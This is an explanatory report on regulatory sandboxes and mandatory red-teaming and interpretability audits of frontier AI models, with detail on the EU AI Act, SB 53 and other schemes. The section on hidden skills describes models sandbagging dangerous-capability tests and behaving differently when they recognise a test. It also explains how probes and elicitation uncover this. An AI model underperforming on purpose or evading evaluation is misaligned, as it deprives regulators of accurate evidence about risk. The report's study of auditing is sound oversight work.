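# Mandatory Red-Teaming and Interpretability Audits for Frontier AI Models in Regulatory Sandboxes

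## What are regulatory sandboxes, red-teaming and interpretability audits?

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have both agreed on. A British financial regulator devised the first one in the 2010s, and governments have since extended the idea to artificial intelligence. A regulator could in principle use a sandbox to require developers of the most capable AI models to accept two kinds of examination. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. In an interpretability audit, an examiner studies the computations inside the model as well as its answers. No regulator is yet known to require both in a sandbox.

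### Where regulatory sandboxes come from

The UK Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, whether a sandbox for finance was feasible. The FCA's reply, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), describes a "safe space" for testing products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Start-ups complained that they had to pay for and obtain authorisation before they could find out whether customers wanted their product. Firms that already had authorisation worried that the regulator would allow a novel product and later punish them for it.

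The scheme opened for applications in June 2016, so some histories date it to 2016 and others to the 2015 report. Across the first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50. By October 2017, 41 of the accepted firms had run or were running a test, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017).

A participant gets a case officer and whichever legal tools its test needs. The FCA has most often granted a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test. It can also explain how it interprets its rules in the firm's case, waive or modify a rule, or write a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. These protections are narrower than the phrase "safe space" suggests. The FCA's current page, *Regulatory Sandbox*, calls the scheme "not regulatory exempt". The FCA cannot waive national or international law, and a no-enforcement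 letter lapses when the test ends and does not affect the firm's liability to consumers.

In return, the firm gives up some control and a good deal of information. It submits a proposal, then agrees with the FCA on the limits of the test, the measures of success, the reporting and the safeguards. The test can last at most six months, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. The firm must have a plan for ending the test at any point, and it must give the FCA a final report. Safeguards vary with the product. Qualified human advisers reviewed investment advice produced by software. In many cases, the FCA required firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

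The FCA set up this scheme to promote competition, and firms chose whether to apply. A sandbox that required its participants to undergo thorough tests would keep the plan, the supervision and the final report, but use them for a different purpose.

Regulators in energy, health, transport and data protection have copied the model, according to *From Blueprint to Reality* (Genicot, 2024). *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an American non-profit, cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, 31 of them national ones focused on AI. The EU now requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. Sandboxes differ most in how much legal relief they offer. France's data protection authority declined to call its scheme a "regulatory" sandbox because data protection law gave it no power to lift any legal constraint, even temporarily.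 Legal relief is therefore common in sandboxes but not essential. The regulator's involvement matters more. *Learning from Practice* (2025), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank, uses it to distinguish sandboxes from testbeds, which serve purely technical trials.

### The engineers' sandbox

Software engineers used the word "sandbox" before regulators did. In computing, it means a closed-off setting in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a restricted, controlled execution environment". "Test environment" is a clearer name for this, and it leaves "sandbox" free for the legal arrangement.

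AI testers rely on closed test environments because many current models run code, open files and send commands to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes its set-up in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. The testing software sits outside the closed environment. When the model issues a command to run code, the software passes it into the environment, where the code runs isolated from real systems. Testers can limit the model's tools, restrict its access to networks, including the internet, and strengthen the barrier between the environment and the host computer. Some of AISI's tests check whether a model can break out of the environment.

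Either kind of sandbox can exist without the other. The FCA's firms tested on real customers in a live market, and a laboratory may run isolated tests every day with no regulator involved. An advanced AI model in a regulatory sandbox would probably also need an isolated test environment. The FCA contains harm largely by keeping tests short and limiting the number of customers, which works for a payments app. But a model that can attack computer systems could do damage during testing even with no customers, so the supervising authority would have to consider how well the test environment is isolated as well as the terms of the plan.

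### What is inside a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as performing no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model because its rivals improve. Brundage and colleagues considered defining the frontier by computing power or money spent, but preferred capability because it is more directly related to risk.

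A language model of this kind turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for each piece of text that might come next. The *weights* are the numbers in this calculation that are learned during training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The *activations* are the intermediate results, which change with every input.

A toy network shows the difference. It takes one or two words as input and scores the reply "go". It represents "not" as the pair (1, 0) and "safe" as the pair (0, 1), and adds the pairs if both words appear. One hidden unit sums the two numbers in the resulting pair, subtracts 1, and turns any negative result into zero. The score for "go" is the second number in the pair minus twice the hidden unit's value.

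| Input | Pair | Hidden unit | Score for "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | (0, 1) | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − (2 × 0) = 1 |
| "not safe" | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − (2 × 1) = −1 |

The weights here are the fixed quantities, such as the codes for the words and the 2 in the last step, and they are the same in both rows. The hidden unit's value is an activation, which is 0 in one row and 1 in the other. The scores alone show that the word "not" makes a difference. Reading the hidden unit also shows where the network represents the negation. An observer can test that interpretation by forcing the unit to zero for the input "not safe", which raises the score from −1 to 1.

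Real models are much harder to interpret because they have billions of weights or more, their units are unlabeled, and a single idea is usually spread over many units. But much interpretability work is based on the same two operations as the toy case, reading an activation and changing it.

### Two ways to look for a hidden skill

Suppose a new model fails every test of breaking into a well-defended computer network, and its developer reports that it cannot do so. A regulator wants to know whether the model lacks the skill or performs worse in tests than it could elsewhere. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, a term unrelated to regulatory sandboxes. Brundage and colleagues expect sandbagging to become more likely as systems grow more capable.

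A red-teamer tests a model from the outside, by trying to make it do a task. She starts with a plain request. If the model fails, she may reword the task, split it into harmless-looking steps, supply better tools, allow a hundred attempts where the developer allowed five, or disguise the task as routine maintenance so that it doesn't resemble a test. If she has access to the weights, she may also train the model briefly on solved examples and check whether its performance improves by more than so little training could explain. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. One success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions and refutes the developer's claim that it can't. A week of failures is harder to interpret, because a better red-teamer might have succeeded.

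An interpretability auditor looks in the model's activations for traces of the skill or of its suppression. To get examples where she already knows why the model failed, she might instruct it to fail some easy tasks on purpose and record its activations, then record them again on tasks it can't do. She uses both sets of recordings to train a probe, a small classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of failure, and runs it while the model fails the break-in test. A reading that resembles deliberate failure is grounds for suspicion, even if the model's written answer looks like an honest attempt. It isn't yet proof, because the probe may have learned to recognise her instruction to fail rather than deliberate failure itself. To check, she can alter the suspicious activations, as in the toy network, and see whether the missing skill comes back.

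### When a test becomes an audit

Neither woman has carried out an audit yet. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. "The model completed 3 of 40 break-in tasks" is the result of an evaluation, and the developer's own staff can produce it. An audit determines whether a claim is true or a standard is met. As they define it, a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance about them. For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

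The auditor in the example therefore needs a criterion for judging the result, because 3 out of 40 could otherwise reassure one reader and alarm another. A hypothetical criterion is that the model completes no more than 2 of the 40 tasks after two weeks of work by skilled testers. The model fails that criterion. Red-teaming and interpretability are both ways of collecting evidence for such a judgement, and interpretability work counts as an audit only if somebody independent compares the findings with a stated criterion.

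### What the auditor may see

Whether the auditor can collect that evidence depends on what the developer lets her reach. The usual vocabulary has three grades.

| Access | What the auditor can reach | What she can do about the hidden skill |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Reword the task, add tools, repeat it many times |
| Grey-box | Something more, short of full access to the internals: for example the probabilities behind each word, or a version without safety filters | Also check whether filters, rather than inability, explain the failures |
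| White-box | Weights and activations | Also retrain the model on the task, train a probe, alter activations |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least the first grade of access. It points out that black-box testing yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and is easy to repeat. It also claims that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds for a system that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. The model in the hidden-skill example may not, because a model that recognises a test (known as evaluation awareness) can answer differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that access to weights and activations lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more closely, and retrain it. It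 adds a category that the three grades leave out, "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

Definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ties each grade to an amount of background information, from minimal through substantial to comprehensive. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, instead uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, instructions and records of tool use that a business holds when it deploys somebody else's model. Its white-box investigator also has the training data, which white-box access in the 2024 discussion of audit evidence typically excludes. Under a legal duty to provide "grey-box access", one auditor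 could therefore receive server logs and another a model with its filters off, so a workable rule would have to list the items to be provided.

The same forensic paper uses an external regulator called in after the fact as its standard example of an investigator with only black-box access. Such a regulator could order the developer in the example to prove that its model hides no dangerous skill, but its auditors could not read the model's activations or retrain its weights. They could report only that the model failed every version of the task they tried, which the developer had already said. Auditors' access therefore limits what a rule can effectively require, because it limits what their tests can show.

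## Does any sandbox or law require these audits today?

As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's sandbox articles do not require a company to red-team a frontier model or let an auditor examine the model's internals. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and allow the European Commission to demand access to their weights. Those rules apply whether or not a developer enters a sandbox. California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that mainly require disclosure, and the British and Singaporean schemes are voluntary.

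### What a company agrees to in an EU sandbox

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 57 requires every member state to make sure its authorities set up at least one national AI sandbox. The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which covers the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work, according to *Chapter VI Measures in Support of Innovation*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended text.

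No company has to enter. Under Article 58, the Commission must write detailed rules that keep sandboxes open to any "applying provider" that meets the selection criteria, and authorities must answer an application within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. ("Provider" is the Act's word for a company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name.)

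Because the plan covers methodology, an authority could propose two weeks of red-teaming or a study of the model's activations. If the company agreed, the proposed work would go into the plan; otherwise, the company could withdraw its application and continue developing its product under the ordinary rules. Article 57 directs authorities to help identify risks and check whether the company's countermeasures work, but leaves the choice of tests to the parties. Article 58 comes a little closer to interpretability by setting a goal for sandboxes to help develop tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining" AI systems, but this goal gives the people who run sandboxes no right to inspect a participant's model.

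When a company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of what it successfully completed. The bodies that check compliance must take both documents "positively into account" when the company later has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements, though neither amounts to a certificate.

The exit report is also less public than an audit report might be. The original text of Article 57, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, allows publication only if the company and the national authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. A report of a serious red-teaming failure could therefore stay between the company and one national authority. As a partial safeguard, the authority may suspend the tests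 or end the company's participation if testing reveals a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that handles advanced AI.

Authorities cannot impose administrative fines on a participating company for breaches of the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and its terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection can extend to other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

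Companies remain liable for damage they cause while testing in a sandbox. Suppose a company tests software that books travel for real customers, and the software pays the wrong hotel. If the company followed the sandbox plan, the authority might be unable to fine it, but a customer who lost money could still claim compensation under the usual liability law.

### A later deadline and an optional EU sandbox

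Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up national AI sandboxes. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed that deadline by a year. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A member state with no working AI sandbox in December 2026 has therefore not missed the deadline.

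The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox, which matters for frontier developers because it would cover two groups of systems listed in Article 75(1). The first is AI systems built on a general-purpose model that was developed by the same provider or by a company in the same corporate group. A chatbot from the laboratory that trained its underlying model would usually qualify. The second is AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. A start-up that builds a legal assistant on another company's model would normally apply to a national sandbox instead.

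The first group has exceptions. National authorities keep control of AI in products with their own EU safety legislation, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, and of certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

A frontier developer could take a new product to an EU sandbox if the AI Office opened one. The law allows the AI Office to do so but does not require it, and gives priority to small and medium-sized enterprises and to slightly larger firms that have outgrown that category. The companies whose models raise the greatest concern would probably wait behind companies with far fewer resources.

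The Commission then adopted common operating rules, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal the next day, nearly a year after the Commission published a draft. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation, reproduces the 26 introductory paragraphs (recitals) that explain the regulation's purpose.

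None of the recitals mentions adversarial testing, a model's internals or general-purpose models. They mainly cover access, consistency between countries and help with compliance. Small firms should normally pay nothing, while authorities may charge other participants the actual cost of their services. Authorities should select applicants based on the project's legal or practical difficulty, how much regulators would learn from it, its public benefit and how innovative the system is. The recitals also encourage authorities to offer testing facilities or direct participants to them, and to involve research laboratories and notified bodies, which certify products under EU law. They state that completing a sandbox neither authorises the sale of a system nor creates a legal presumption that it complies.

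Recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation, but its articles create the duties, so this silence is only weak evidence about what the articles contain. The parent law sets a firmer limit. Article 58 requires the Commission to specify the details of sandboxes that companies apply to join, and an implementing regulation cannot force frontier developers to enter them, though it could set terms for those that choose to. Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the regulation, lists one eligibility condition: applicants must show that their technology is not yet on the market, or that they have changed it so substantially that it needs a new check. An unchanged model that has been on sale for a year would fail that condition, even if its internals were poorly understood.

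### Where the duties on frontier models sit

All these provisions concern AI *systems*. The AI Act treats *models* separately. A general-purpose AI model is a set of trained weights that can perform many kinds of task. A developer makes a system by adding an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps a connection to email or the web, and offering the result as a product, and thousands of systems may use the same model.

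The Act's duties on models are in Chapter V and have applied since 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed capable enough for this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Red-teaming is therefore legally required for the models at issue. But a provider can use its own staff to do it, which makes the result an evaluation rather than an audit as Brundage and colleagues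 use the term. Article 55 also does not mention interpretability, though the "state of the art" requirement might eventually cover it if inspecting a model's internals became a normal part of good testing practice.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) partly fills the first of these gaps. Independent experts drafted it with the AI Office's support to help providers comply with Chapter V. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent external evaluators assess models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar enough to another that has already proved acceptably safe, and when the signatory searches properly but cannot find suitable evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with Article 55 in other ways. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. The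 commitment does not require signatories to give every evaluator the model's weights and activations.

Article 92 grants the broadest access. It lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the information it requested from the provider is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The article mentions access through a programming interface, the usual way for software to send inputs to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

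The details came in July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Rather than promise "white-box access", a phrase with several meanings, the regulation lists what the Commission may ask for:

- access through a programming interface, or the provider's internal access
- the source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
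- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while somebody interacts with the model.

Evaluators may have as much access as the provider's own employees, and the provider must remove technical constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also order the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

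This access would be enough for an interpretability audit as well as for red-teaming with a retrained model.

The regulation allows the Commission to carry out an interpretability audit but leaves it to decide when one is worth doing. A provider can release a new model without first undergoing an evaluation under Article 92. Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a decision must specify the means, the conditions and the time limit.

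The Omnibus gave the AI Office comparable powers over the AI systems it supervises under Article 75(1). The AI Office can inspect business premises, appoint external experts and auditors, and order companies to provide access to these systems and explain them. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to compel a company to submit to an investigation or inspection. So even products that could enter the AI Office's sandbox may face a compulsory examination outside it.

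### The first steps towards enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models had legal duties for a year before the European Commission's powers to enforce them, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026. The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission described these talks as its first tool of choice and expected to continue or intensify them after August. It would use its formal powers if talks were not enough.

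Those powers include requesting information and access to a model, ordering that a risk be reduced, and ordering that a model be restricted or withdrawn from the market. The European Commission's July regulation adds an urgent procedure for risks of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Under it, the Commission may block a model from the market before formally opening a case that could lead to a fine. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement, meaning evidence that would establish a breach unless the provider rebutted it.

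Before imposing a fine, the Commission must ordinarily send its preliminary findings to the provider and allow at least 21 days for written observations. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million, since 3% would be only €6 million. A provider can be fined for intentionally or negligently refusing access for an evaluation, so declining to open a model's internals to an audit could be expensive, although the provider could still dispute the request in court.

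### Can a sandbox protect a model provider from these fines?

It is unclear whether a sandbox's protection from fines covers fines under Article 101. The article that grants this protection and Article 101 don't refer to each other, and the wording can be read either way.

Article 57's broad protection favours the developer. It rules out administrative fines "for infringements of this Regulation", and the duty to conduct adversarial testing is in the same regulation. The developer's argument is strongest in a sandbox run by the AI Office. Under the Omnibus, references to national authorities in the sandbox chapter then mean the AI Office where relevant, and the Act treats the AI Office as the Commission. A developer that had followed the Commission's guidance in good faith could object if the Commission fined it for the same conduct.

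The rest of the text mostly supports the opposite reading. The sandbox plan covers a system, while Article 55 places duties on the provider of a model. The Commission alone supervises those duties, so a national authority has no power to waive them. Article 101 also provides for "fines", whereas the Act uses "administrative fines" for the penalties on companies that breach its rules on systems. When the Commission sets the amount of an Article 101 fine, it must take account of the provider's commitments, including those in codes of practice, but the article does not mention sandbox participation.

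Article 57 is also oddly worded. It keeps "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but the next sentence makes protection from fines depend on what "prospective providers" do. A company that already sells a model is a provider of that model, even if it is only a prospective provider of the new product under test.

The more natural reading is that the sandbox protects a company from fines over the system it is testing, but the Commission can still fine the company over the model inside that system. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. Until it does, a frontier developer has little reason to enter a sandbox for protection from fines under Article 101, and would be especially unwise to refuse an evaluation under Article 92 in the belief that a sandbox plan allowed it to.

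### The United States

American law on frontier models comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including their approach to using outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

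SB 53 requires a developer to disclose in a published summary whether outsiders tested its model. It doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing, so a developer can report that there was none, and it doesn't give testers a right to the model's weights.

New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its main duties do not yet apply as of December 2026.

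Two California bills from 2025 covered outside auditors and certifiers of AI rather than developers' own reports. As introduced, SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers that obtained a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Each bill had to pass or lapse by the end of California's legislative session in August 2026. The disclosure duties in California and New York do not settle whether an outside audit is required anywhere in the United States. That depends partly on the outcome of these two bills and on the terms of Illinois SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

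The closest federal proposal to a regulatory sandbox is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. Like earlier sandboxes, it would mainly loosen rules. Companies could ask the White House science office to arrange a waiver or modification of federal regulations while they tested or sold an AI product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed. Applicants would have to describe the foreseeable risks and how they planned to reduce them, but the bill would not require audits of frontier models.

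On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and places no legal obligation on the companies. A commitment to have an auditor also leaves open whether the auditor will red-team the model, read its activations or only check that the company followed its own procedures.

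### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Britain has separate arrangements for sandboxes and for frontier testing. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI in medical devices. The MHRA is expanding its sandbox work, partly with the National Health Service, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The Airlock helps companies and the regulator work out how to assess products such as diagnostic software. It does not require frontier developers to submit their general-purpose models.

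AISI tests such models, sometimes before release, but it relies on agreements with developers and has no statutory power to demand access. In October 2025 the government proposed AI Growth Labs, which would relax selected rules while companies tested AI products under supervision. That proposal also concerned particular uses of AI, such as in health care and housing.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox is closer in purpose to auditing. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, opened it in July 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, which the agency had set up. The sandbox pairs organisations that use generative AI with specialist testers, who may try to make an application leak data or act against its instructions. Participation is voluntary, and the testers examine a finished application in the setting where it is used, such as a hospital or bank, rather than a frontier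 model's weights. The EU requires testing of frontier models, but not inside a sandbox.

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Internals" means weights or activations.

| Instrument | Sandbox? | Binding on developers? | Red-teaming required? | Access to internals required? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 57–58 | Yes, national | Entry is voluntary; agreed terms apply inside | No, unless the plan includes it | No, unless the plan includes it | States must have one by 2 August 2027 |
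| AI Office sandbox, Article 57(3a) | Yes, at EU level | Entry would be voluntary | No, unless the plan includes it | No, unless the plan includes it | Optional since 27 July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, but the developer may do it | Not named | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | No | Voluntary to sign | Part of the evaluation methods; external evaluators with exceptions | No fixed requirement | July 2025 |
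| EU AI Act, Article 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | No | Yes, when the Commission requests access | The Commission may carry it out | Yes, if the Commission asks for it | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Not specifically | No | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, once in effect | Not specifically | No | From 1 January 2027 |
| SANDBOX Act | Yes | Proposal; entry would be voluntary | Not specifically | No | Introduced September 2025 |
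| White House Accord | No | No | Not among the reported terms | Not among the reported terms | 29 September 2026 |
| UK AI Airlock | Yes, for medical devices | Voluntary | No general requirement | No | Expanding in 2026 |
| AISI testing | No | Voluntary | By agreement | By agreement | Ongoing |
| Singapore Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Yes, for applications | Voluntary | Depends on the agreed tests | No | Since July 2025 |

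## Why use a sandbox rather than a licence or a general audit law?

A government that wants independent audits of frontier models has at least four options. It can make the audits a condition of entering a regulatory sandbox, require them before release as drug regulators do, impose a general audit duty on every developer, or rely on developers' promises. A sandbox is suitable while regulators are still learning how to audit these models. But it gives regulators little power over a developer that stays out, so it works best when another law already requires that developer to accept an examination.

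### Four routes to the same audit

Take again the developer whose new model fails every break-in test. The regulator wants both red-teaming and a study of the model's activations.

In a sandbox, the regulator proposes a plan that includes red-teaming and an interpretability audit, and offers the developer a benefit in return, such as protection from fines. The developer can decline the offer.

Under approval regulation, the developer cannot release the model until the regulator has seen the test results and agreed. The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this kind of regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto over what the company does next.

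A general audit law would work like the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Every developer above some threshold would have to admit an auditor. A developer that refused would face a fine or an order, though its model might stay on sale in the meantime. The EU's requirement that the most capable models be tested is similar, except that developers may do the testing themselves.

Voluntary commitments, like the agreements behind AISI's tests, are the quickest to arrange, but the developer decides how much testing to allow and can change its mind.

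| Route | Who undergoes the audit? | What happens if a developer refuses? | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox condition | Developers that apply | It stays outside and follows the ordinary rules | Regulator and developer can revise the tests as they learn | No hold over a developer that stays out |
| Approval before release | Every developer of a covered model | It cannot release the model | The developer earns nothing until it produces evidence | The regulator needs reliable tests and a pass mark |
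| General audit duty | Every covered developer | It faces a fine or an order | The same duty applies to all competitors | The law may fix a method before anyone knows which methods work |
| Voluntary commitment | Developers that make the promise | It may suffer bad publicity | Testing can start without new legislation | The developer sets the terms |

### The case for a sandbox

Nobody has yet settled what a good audit of a frontier model looks like, so a law that fixed the method now could require companies to repeat a weak test for years. A sandbox plan can change from one participant to the next, and a regulator that follows several audits closely will learn which tests find problems.

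Financial regulators have used sandboxes to develop rules. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), a study of 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries, describes how Malaysia's central bank let two technology firms and seven banks test remote identity checks for new customers, then published draft rules on the practice in December 2019. Dubai's financial regulator gave an automated investment adviser a restricted licence, studied how the business worked, and developed suitable rules during the test.

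These regulators had an easier job than an AI auditor would. A bank can usually verify a customer's identity, whereas an auditor who reads a model's activations may have no independent way to check her conclusion. The World Bank also reports that some policymakers attributed rule changes to open discussion with companies. A regulator can have such discussions without a sandbox, as AISI does.

Confidentiality is a second attraction, though a general audit law could impose equal secrecy. A red-teaming report can contain instructions for making a model help with a cyberattack, and a developer will speak more freely if the report stays private. Spain's AI sandbox promises permanent confidentiality for participants' business plans, trade secrets and intellectual property, according to Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Ahern still expects companies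 to hesitate, because the same authority may be dealing with their competitors. These concerns are a reason to protect audit findings under any of the four routes.

The third attraction is that a regulator can trade legal protection for access. One example in the World Bank's study is Upstart, an American lender that used machine learning to judge borrowers partly by their education and employment history. This raised the question of whether it discriminated unlawfully. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ran a series of tests, including one that processed the same loan application with traditional data and with Upstart's model. It then gave the company a no-action letter, which reduced the risk of enforcement under a specific fair-lending law, and Upstart continued to supply the agency with simulations. The agency reported in 2019 that the model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional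 models, at interest rates 16% lower.

Upstart had a specific legal worry, and the agency offering the letter was the one that could take legal action over it. A European sandbox offers a frontier developer less, because its protection may not cover fines over the underlying model. A regulator that wanted access to weights and activations in return would probably have to offer more.

### What financial sandboxes have shown

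The best evidence on the effects of a sandbox comes from the FCA's scheme, which accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used data on British financial technology firms from the start of 2014 to mid-2019 to study whether entry helped companies raise money.

The FCA chose promising applicants who might have attracted investors anyway, so simply comparing participants with other firms would mislead. Cornelli and colleagues instead compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that the FCA accepted in later rounds, since both groups passed the same selection process. They also matched participants with outside firms of similar age, industry and location whose chief executives were of the same sex, and compared how funding changed in each group.

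Both methods gave almost the same result. Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, and were 50% more likely to raise any. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

None of these outcomes measures safety. A company can raise more money, survive longer and file more patents while selling a harmful product. According to the 2020 study, too little time had passed to judge effects on consumers or financial stability.

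The timing of the funding also matters for audits. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and by the fourth it was small and statistically insignificant. FCA tests last up to six months, so investors were responding largely before the final test reports existed, and they seem to have rewarded firms for being admitted, regardless of the results. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission worked as a stamp of approval, alongside the regulatory help firms received.

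The World Bank cites a survey in which half of the regulators said live testing had led them to change a regulation, and 36% said they had fully authorised firms afterwards. The World Bank's text attributes these figures to a survey it ran with CGAP, a body that works on financial services for the poor, but its chart attributes them to the Bank for International Settlements. If the source is CGAP-World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which drew 31 responses from 62 regulators, half is about 15 regulators. A changed regulation shows that a regulator acted on what it saw, but the new rule may be stricter or looser than the old one.

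The World Bank also knew of no recorded consumer complaint against a firm in a sandbox. That is mildly reassuring about payment apps, whose customers notice when money goes missing, but it is little evidence about frontier models, because a dangerous capability that nobody has used produces no complaints.

### Why would a frontier developer enter?

The most serious objection to relying on a sandbox is that developers can decline to join. Even firms that a sandbox is meant to help may stay away. Australia's first financial sandbox attracted one start-up in seven months, after which the government loosened the terms. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers and strong testing teams may see an AI sandbox as duplicate work. They may also fear what a regulator will find.

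Financial firms had an incentive to enter sandboxes, which gave them an easier first step towards the licence they needed. In the survey that the World Bank cites, 52% of regulators temporarily waived the full licensing requirements but required full authorisation at the end of the test. Frontier developers lack this incentive because the EU does not require a licence to release a general-purpose model.

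One way to make staying out of a sandbox less attractive is to require by law an audit of every frontier model. A developer could then meet that requirement through either a standard audit or a sandbox in which it helped to shape the tests.

Critics also point out that sandboxes exist to help small firms and to lighten rules. Most participants in the FCA's scheme were start-ups or small and medium-sized firms. The 12 projects chosen from 44 applications for Spain's AI sandbox included a credit-rating tool, a facial recognition system and software that screens job candidates. An authority that supervises products for such particular uses may learn little about testing a frontier model.

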